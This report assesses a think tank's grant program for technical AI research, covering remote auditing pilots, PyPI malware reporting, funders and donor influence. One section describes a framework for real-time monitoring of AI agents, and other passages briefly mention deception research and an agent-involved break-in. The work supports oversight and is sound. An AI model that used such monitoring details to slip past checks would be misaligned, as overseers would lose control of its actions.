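With a small $\varepsilon$, the results look nearly the same whether or not any one person is in the data. Each query uses up some $\varepsilon$, and the company limits the total, which is called the privacy budget. For a count in which each person appears once, a standard method adds noise averaging $1/\varepsilon$ in size. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, a count is off by about 10 on average, and a researcher with a budget of 1 can make ten such queries. An error of 10 hardly affects a count of 50,000 but is twice the size of a count of 5. This makes extremist content harder to study if few people see it.

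OpenMined tested the system at LinkedIn and the video site Dailymotion, where four outside researchers ran queries. According to OpenDP, the project whose software added the noise, LinkedIn opened about 70 million rows of data, each recording the top post in a user's feed in one session, and gave every researcher a separate privacy budget. In *New Research Shows Promise for Safe, Secure & Private Auditing*, OpenMined reports that LinkedIn's algorithm spread recommendations more evenly than Dailymotion's, which gave 75% of its recommendations to the top 10% of videos. The researchers also studied how LinkedIn distributes job postings across industries and how Dailymotion's algorithms handle suggestive content.

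These results show that outsiders can get useful answers from data they never hold, but they leave open the question about radicalization that led to the project. OpenMined wrote in the UK case study that privacy, security and intellectual property are no longer legitimate barriers to oversight. That claim is too strong. The same case study says that PySyft was not ready for pilots on private data without OpenMined's help. Companies could also still refuse code and set the budget. Running code on a company's server does not by itself prove that the company loaded the right data, a problem similar to the swapped answers that Goyal and colleagues studied.

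FRG was one of several backers. OpenMined says Microsoft pledged $500,000 to the research. The project was later one of 50 chosen from 770 submissions for the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025. This suggests interest from policymakers, but it isn't evidence of wider use. A system like PySyft could in principle let auditors run tests on a language model's hidden layers without taking the weights away. The pilots covered recommendation data, so they did not test this use.

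### Matching monitoring to what an agent can do

An audit examines a system at one point in time, but an AI agent, which uses software tools to carry out tasks, can cause harm at any step. FRG funded the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together companies, academics and civil society groups, to develop a framework for monitoring agents after deployment. The Partnership released *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* in September 2025 and describes it in *Agents of Change* as the first publication from its work on such a framework. FRG's support for this report is unconfirmed, though one co-author, Mia Hoffmann, works at CSET.

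Real-time failure detection means that software follows an agent's actions as they happen, flags anything unusual, and stops the agent or calls in a person. The Partnership on AI bases the amount of monitoring on three properties:

- Stakes are the seriousness of a possible failure. Scheduling a meeting is low-stakes, while changing critical code or handling someone's financial data is high-stakes.
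- Reversibility is how easily someone can undo an action. A mistake in a test environment is easy to fix, but a sent message or a bank transfer usually isn't.
- Affordances are what the agent's design enables it to do. An agent that picks its own tools and remembers earlier sessions can fail in more complicated ways than one with a fixed procedure.

Affordances are the part of the framework closest to an agent's reach, but they describe the agent's design rather than how many people or systems it can affect.

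An agent might draft an invoice, send it and then pay a supplier. A developer could let it write the draft with light checks, since a person can correct the text. Before the payment, the software should check the amount and recipient and hold the transfer for approval if either looks wrong. The Partnership on AI also recommends checks across steps, because a series of actions can add up to a failure even when each looks harmless. Such checks would matter in a case like the Hugging Face break-in, which involved thousands of actions.

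The framework's example tables sort actions into two groups for each property, so developers still have to decide how to handle mixed cases, such as a low-stakes but irreversible action. Monitoring an agent can also cost about as much as running it, and too many false alarms can overwhelm the people who receive them. In *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale*, Madhulika Srikumar, who leads the organization's safety program, treats large-scale monitoring as infrastructure that companies have yet to build. She argues that limits on what agents may do protect only against failures that someone predicted.

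### Faster reports of malicious Python software

The Python Software Foundation's grant was for improving how the Python Package Index (PyPI), a public site where programmers share and download Python software, handles reports of malware. Anyone can upload a package, and some people upload malware. When the project began in 2023, Mohanan wrote that reports came in by email and administrators sorted them by hand. They struggled with duplicate reports and could not easily measure how long a fix took.

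| | Emailed reports in 2023 | Later system |
|---|---|---|
| Sending a report | Email to the administrators | Button on the package's page, or a test interface through which trusted reporters' software can file reports |
| Content | Little fixed structure | A reason and, from the web button, a link to the suspicious code |
| Handling a suspect package | Remove it or leave it available | Can also quarantine it, which blocks easy installation during an investigation |
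| Record after removal | None kept with the package | Since March 2024, PyPI keeps the reports for analysis |

*Malware Reporting Evolved*, a post on PyPI's blog, announced the button and the new interface. PyPI's security engineer reviewed the first year in *Safety & Security Engineer* and credited CSET and Amazon Web Services with making his job and the malware project possible. Between March 2024 and the review that summer, PyPI received 498 reports through the button and 403 through the interface.

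According to the review, administrators also resolved over 90% of all issues within 24 hours. That figure covers the period from August 2023, but the new reporting system began only in February 2024, so it mixes the old and new methods. PyPI had no comparable figure for the earlier emails and had also just hired a full-time security engineer, so the 90% figure doesn't show how much the new system helped.

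A chart of malware that PyPI removed in 2024 provides better evidence. It shows that the time packages stayed online fell from months and days to hours and minutes. The chart leaves out nights and weekends because PyPI had no round-the-clock team. One report still waited just over four days around the July 4 holiday. Administrators continued to judge each report themselves, although one of the project's original aims was to set rules for automatic takedowns.

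CSET does not explain on its program page why an AI program paid for this work. The most likely reason is that AI developers rely heavily on Python packages, and a malicious one could give an intruder access to a company's passwords or model weights. That would fit FRG's interest in preventing unauthorized access to AI systems. CSET describes the grant as work on "security incident reporting infrastructure", so it may also have wanted a working example for reporting AI incidents, though both explanations are inferences.

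## A think tank as a funder of technical research

A donor who wants research on AI safety can pay a laboratory directly, so a think tank that acts as an intermediary has to add something. It can choose questions that officials face, find teams able to answer them, and turn the answers into advice. There is fairly good public evidence that FRG chooses such questions and finds such teams, but little that it turns the answers into advice.

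### Questions, teams and advice

CSET says in its *Funding Policy* that its research agenda comes partly from policymakers' questions and partly from topics its own staff identify. FRG's first two calls look like staff choices. In both, CSET explained why the question mattered to policymakers but named no official or agency that had asked it.

The staff chose at least one topic well, because CSET probably issued its call on internal deployment more than a year before the Hugging Face break-in. In the summer of 2025, CSET also held a closed-door workshop on using AI to automate AI research. According to CSET's *2025 Annual Report* (2026), AI insiders were discussing this subject constantly, but it hardly came up in policy conversations.

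Several grantees did work that CSET's analysts could not have done. For example, only the people who run PyPI can change how it handles malware reports. In the 2024 round, FRG selected a new group of grantees "to close the year", according to CSET's *2024 Annual Report* (2025), for projects on how developers decide to release frontier models. The report doesn't name them, but the grants to Henderson, Liang and Ho, the Partnership on AI and the Berkeley team all fit the description. CSET had planned to choose by 4 October, so the selection may have run some weeks late.

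The same report contains the best evidence of practical use. In 2024, OpenMined helped Anthropic and the UK government carry out what CSET calls a first-of-its-kind testing exercise, using new infrastructure for examining a company's AI models without exposing private data or trade secrets. This extended OpenMined's work beyond the recommendation data in its LinkedIn and Dailymotion pilots. But the grant on CSET's list was for the Christchurch Call project, and CSET does not say whether FRG's money paid for the exercise with Anthropic or what the government learned from it.

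FRG also reaches policymakers by bringing them together with technical experts. In 2024 it co-hosted a workshop on AI agents, which led to a report. CSET describes the report as influential but doesn't name anyone it influenced.

Toner testified on AI governance before the Senate Judiciary Committee in September 2024, and before a House subcommittee on trade secrets in 2025. CSET's annual reports do not link either appearance to a grantee's findings. CSET does credit research by its own staff with influencing policy. CSET (2023) says that its semiconductor research helped lay the groundwork for the CHIPS and Science Act, and that a White House order on investment in China reflected some of the policies in a CSET report. These are CSET's own judgments of its influence, and its annual reports for 2023 to 2025 make no comparable claim for an FRG grant. The 2025 report does not cover FRG. There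 is no public case in which a grantee's result changed a law, a regulation or an official document.

### Where the money comes from

Open Philanthropy gave CSET a founding grant of $55 million over five years. It explained in *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* that government action could greatly affect the benefits and risks of AI, so policymakers needed good advice. But it worried that useful advice might not yet be possible and that drawing attention to AI and security could lead to premature regulation. It also wrote that it would need to reconsider its support if Matheny left.

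Matheny did leave, and Open Philanthropy gave CSET more money. It added $8 million in January 2021 and recommended another $38.92 million over three years that August. Together with its earlier grant, these come to $101.92 million. CSET announced a $42 million increase at the time, which matches neither 2021 grant, but its total of more than $100 million for 2019 to 2025 agrees with Open Philanthropy's figures.

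Both 2021 grants were for general support. Dewey Murdick, who had succeeded Matheny, said that CSET's researchers could pursue the most important topics "without being wedded to short-term project deliverables". General support matters for a program like FRG because a think tank that owed every donor a particular report would have no money left to grant to others. The Hewlett Foundation's *Georgetown University* entry lists a more ordinary grant of $275,000 for 12 months of general support, awarded in October 2024, which is a little over a third of the maximum FRG award.

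CSET described Toner's grantmaking as a "multimillion dollar" function when it made her interim director in September 2025. It has not published FRG's budget, but nine grants at the $750,000 cap would total $6.75 million, less than 7% of what Open Philanthropy gave. This figure only illustrates the scale, because some grants may have been much smaller and the cap may not have applied to grants made outside the calls.

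CSET's funding has since changed. Its largest donors in 2025 were Craig Falls and Google.org, Google's philanthropic arm, which each gave $1 million or more. Eric Schmidt, the Hewlett Foundation and two other foundations each gave between $100,000 and $1 million, and Apple, Nvidia and others gave less. Open Philanthropy is not on CSET's list of 2025 donors, but the list covers only gifts made that year, so its earlier grants may still have been funding some of CSET's work. Open Philanthropy's support had averaged about $14.6 million a year. The published ranges for 2025 add up to at least $2.4 million in new gifts, though the total could be much higher because the top range has no upper limit.

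CSET does not say which donors fund FRG. If the new money comes in smaller amounts with more conditions, grants to outsiders would be easy to cut.

### Other ways to pay for the same research

Open Philanthropy also funds technical work directly. Its *Request for Proposals* (2025) offered about $40 million over five months for AI safety research. Open Philanthropy's staff and technical advisors drew up 21 research areas, and acknowledged that the list leaned toward subjects their evaluators already knew. Applicants began by submitting 300 words.

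Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropists finance the AI Safety Fund. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists 11 teams, chosen from over 100 proposals, that share more than $5 million. The fund had asked for proposals late in the previous year, and Granted AI, a grants directory, dates the awards to December 2025. The Meridian Institute, an independent body, ran the fund at first, but the Frontier Model Forum took over after the institute announced in June 2025 that it was closing. The four companies founded the forum, so their own association now manages a fund for independent research on their models.

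The US government's version is AI Forge, which two federal research funders, DARPA and the National Science Foundation (NSF), announced in June 2026. According to DARPA's *AI Forge*, eight frontier AI companies and officials from more than 15 defense and intelligence agencies met in January 2026 to agree on the research challenges. University teams will do the work, with access to computing power and models on a scale that few academics have. NSF says a forum of universities, companies and agencies will fund and guide the projects, and a nonprofit will administer the forum. Griffin (2026), who writes for a grants website, reports the award sizes. *DARPA and NSF Launch AI Forge Initiative*, by the consultancy EverGlade, adds that forum members are expected to share the resulting intellectual property, preferably through open-source licenses.

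| | FRG | Open Philanthropy's 2025 request | AI Safety Fund | AI Forge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the question | CSET staff | The donor and its advisors | The fund | Agencies and AI companies |
| Award size | Up to $750,000 in the first two calls | Typically $50,000 to $5 million | Over $450,000 on average in the second round | About $750,000 to $3 million expected |
| Speed | 93 to 126 days planned, from first deadline to selection | First reply in two weeks; decision about two months after the full proposal | About a year from request to awards | Selection time not public; projects last up to a year |
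| Source of money | CSET's donors | One philanthropic funder | AI companies and philanthropists | US government |

FRG's advantage over the other funders is that the people who write its questions do not work for the companies under study or for agencies that want to use the technology. It is not the largest of these funders, or clearly the fastest. The AI Forge challenges are about making AI understandable, controllable and hard to attack, which companies and agencies both want. Eight AI companies seem less likely to agree to a project on what they should have to disclose about their internal models, which FRG can fund without their agreement.

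A think tank can also hire experts instead of giving them grants, as RAND, a much larger policy research organization, does. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), three of whose five authors work at RAND, draws on a literature review and interviews with 18 experts. It sets out six ways for states to check one another's compliance with rules on large-scale AI, including security features inside chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and whistleblower programs. In-house research needs no application round, and the people who did the analysis can brief officials on it. RAND could also release this study as a working paper before formal peer review.

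The same study shows the limits of in-house work. Baker and colleagues found that many of the technologies have yet to be built or stress-tested, and they list open engineering problems for philanthropists, government institutes and DARPA to fund. Analysts can describe a tamper-proof monitoring device, but someone else has to build one and try to break it. In-house research and grants therefore work well together, because staff can define the problem and grants can pay for the engineering. CSET is reasonably well placed to do both, since it employs data scientists and one of its researchers won a 2024 contest in attacking generative AI systems.

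### The donor's influence

In October 2023, Politico published an investigation into Open Philanthropy's influence in Washington. According to Fortune's summary (2023), Open Philanthropy had ties to OpenAI and Anthropic and was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Critics feared that this network would lead Congress to focus on AI's long-term risks and neglect other problems. Politico also named CSET among the think tanks that had received money from Open Philanthropy.

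FRG is more open to this criticism than most of CSET because its stated subject is what AI may mean for national security "over the long term", and because its director used to work for the donor.

CSET says that its analysis is independent and nonpartisan, and that it does not lobby for specific actions. Employees must disclose outside interests that overlap with their work, and CSET can require them to withdraw from a project. These rules are sensible for staff, but the policy has no equivalent for donors with a stake in a grant's outcome. That gap matters more now than it did in 2023 because Google.org is among the largest recent donors, while FRG pays for research on how deeply outsiders should be able to audit companies like Google.

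CSET has also made its dependence on one donor harder to see. In 2023 it listed Open Philanthropy at $100 million or more, and no other donor above $6 million. The top category on the current list starts at $10 million, so the list no longer shows that one donor gave at least ten times that much.

There is no public evidence that Open Philanthropy chose or blocked any FRG project. The grants for malware reports and research on extremist content address present-day problems, which doesn't fit the claim that the program funds only work on distant ones. The donor's worry about premature regulation is also hard to reconcile with the idea that it was paying for more rules.

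But a donor can have influence without giving instructions. Open Philanthropy backed CSET partly because it believed Matheny broadly shared its approach to doing good. When the 2021 money arrived, CSET's operations director told The Hoya, Georgetown's student newspaper, that the donor could trust CSET to pursue the mission in the grant agreement. A funder that picks like-minded people at the start has little need to interfere later. This seems the more serious form of the objection, and CSET's conflict-of-interest rules can do little about it. A wider range of donors might help, and CSET said in 2023 that it intended to diversify its funding.

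### Overlap, overheads and aging questions

Open Philanthropy already funds technical research directly, so it is fair to ask why it needs a think tank to do the same. Much of what it funds overlaps with FRG's work. Its 21 areas include erasing dangerous knowledge from models and reading their internal activity for signs of misbehavior, both of which come up in research by FRG's grantees. According to Granted AI, the donor's separate governance request also covers standards and model evaluation. Direct funding can also lead to practical use. *Capability evaluations are not on track*, published by the donor under its new name, Coefficient Giving, reports that testers have already used several benchmarks it funded to examine frontier models before release.

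The overlap is partial. In its first call, FRG asked whether assurance of general-purpose systems is possible at all, rather than asking for better techniques. The PyPI grant would not have fit any of the 21 areas, but the Center for AI Safety's grant on deception could easily have come from the donor itself. For a grant like that, the think tank adds value only if it gets the results to officials.

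The 10% limit on indirect costs is another possible objection. If the limit applied to their grants, large universities accepted FRG's money despite it. Small nonprofits are less able to cover overhead above 10%, and there is no public count of teams that didn't apply for this reason.

The lack of public evaluation is harder to defend. Open Philanthropy and the Hewlett Foundation both publish the amounts and dates of their grants to CSET, but CSET doesn't publish these details for the grants it makes. A full evaluation of nine projects might cost more than it is worth, but a list of amounts, dates and resulting papers would cost almost nothing and would let outsiders judge the program without searching through papers' acknowledgments.

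Time is also a problem. If Liang and Ho's grant came from the 2024 round, almost 29 months passed between the first deadline and the paper on audit access in November 2026. The leading models changed several times in that time. AI Forge's organizers, by contrast, plan to revise their list of challenges every six months and keep projects to a year or less. But the question of how much access an auditor needs was still open when the paper appeared, and the delay allowed Goyal and colleagues to discuss the Hugging Face investigation. Findings about particular models age quickly, so a slow funder is better off asking for methods that others can rerun on new models.

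### What another think tank would need

There is no public record of another think tank copying FRG. The nearest recent parallel is the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, a call from several funders that offers up to $1 million for projects lasting one to two years, but the foundation is a research funder, not a policy think tank. FRG is therefore an example others could follow, but it is too early to call it an established model.

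A think tank that wanted to fund technical research would need flexible money that lasts longer than the grants it makes. It can't safely promise a laboratory two years of funding when its own support runs for 12 months.

A smaller think tank would also need people who can tell a sound technical proposal from a weak one. CSET names only two people who run FRG, and Toner's degrees are in chemical engineering and security studies. A smaller think tank could bring in outside reviewers, and it would be more convincing if it published their names.

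Access to policymakers takes longest to build. CSET reported more than 300 briefings and eight testimonies in 2023, and over 12,000 newsletter subscribers a year later. A new grant program elsewhere could hire reviewers within months but would need years to build a similar audience.
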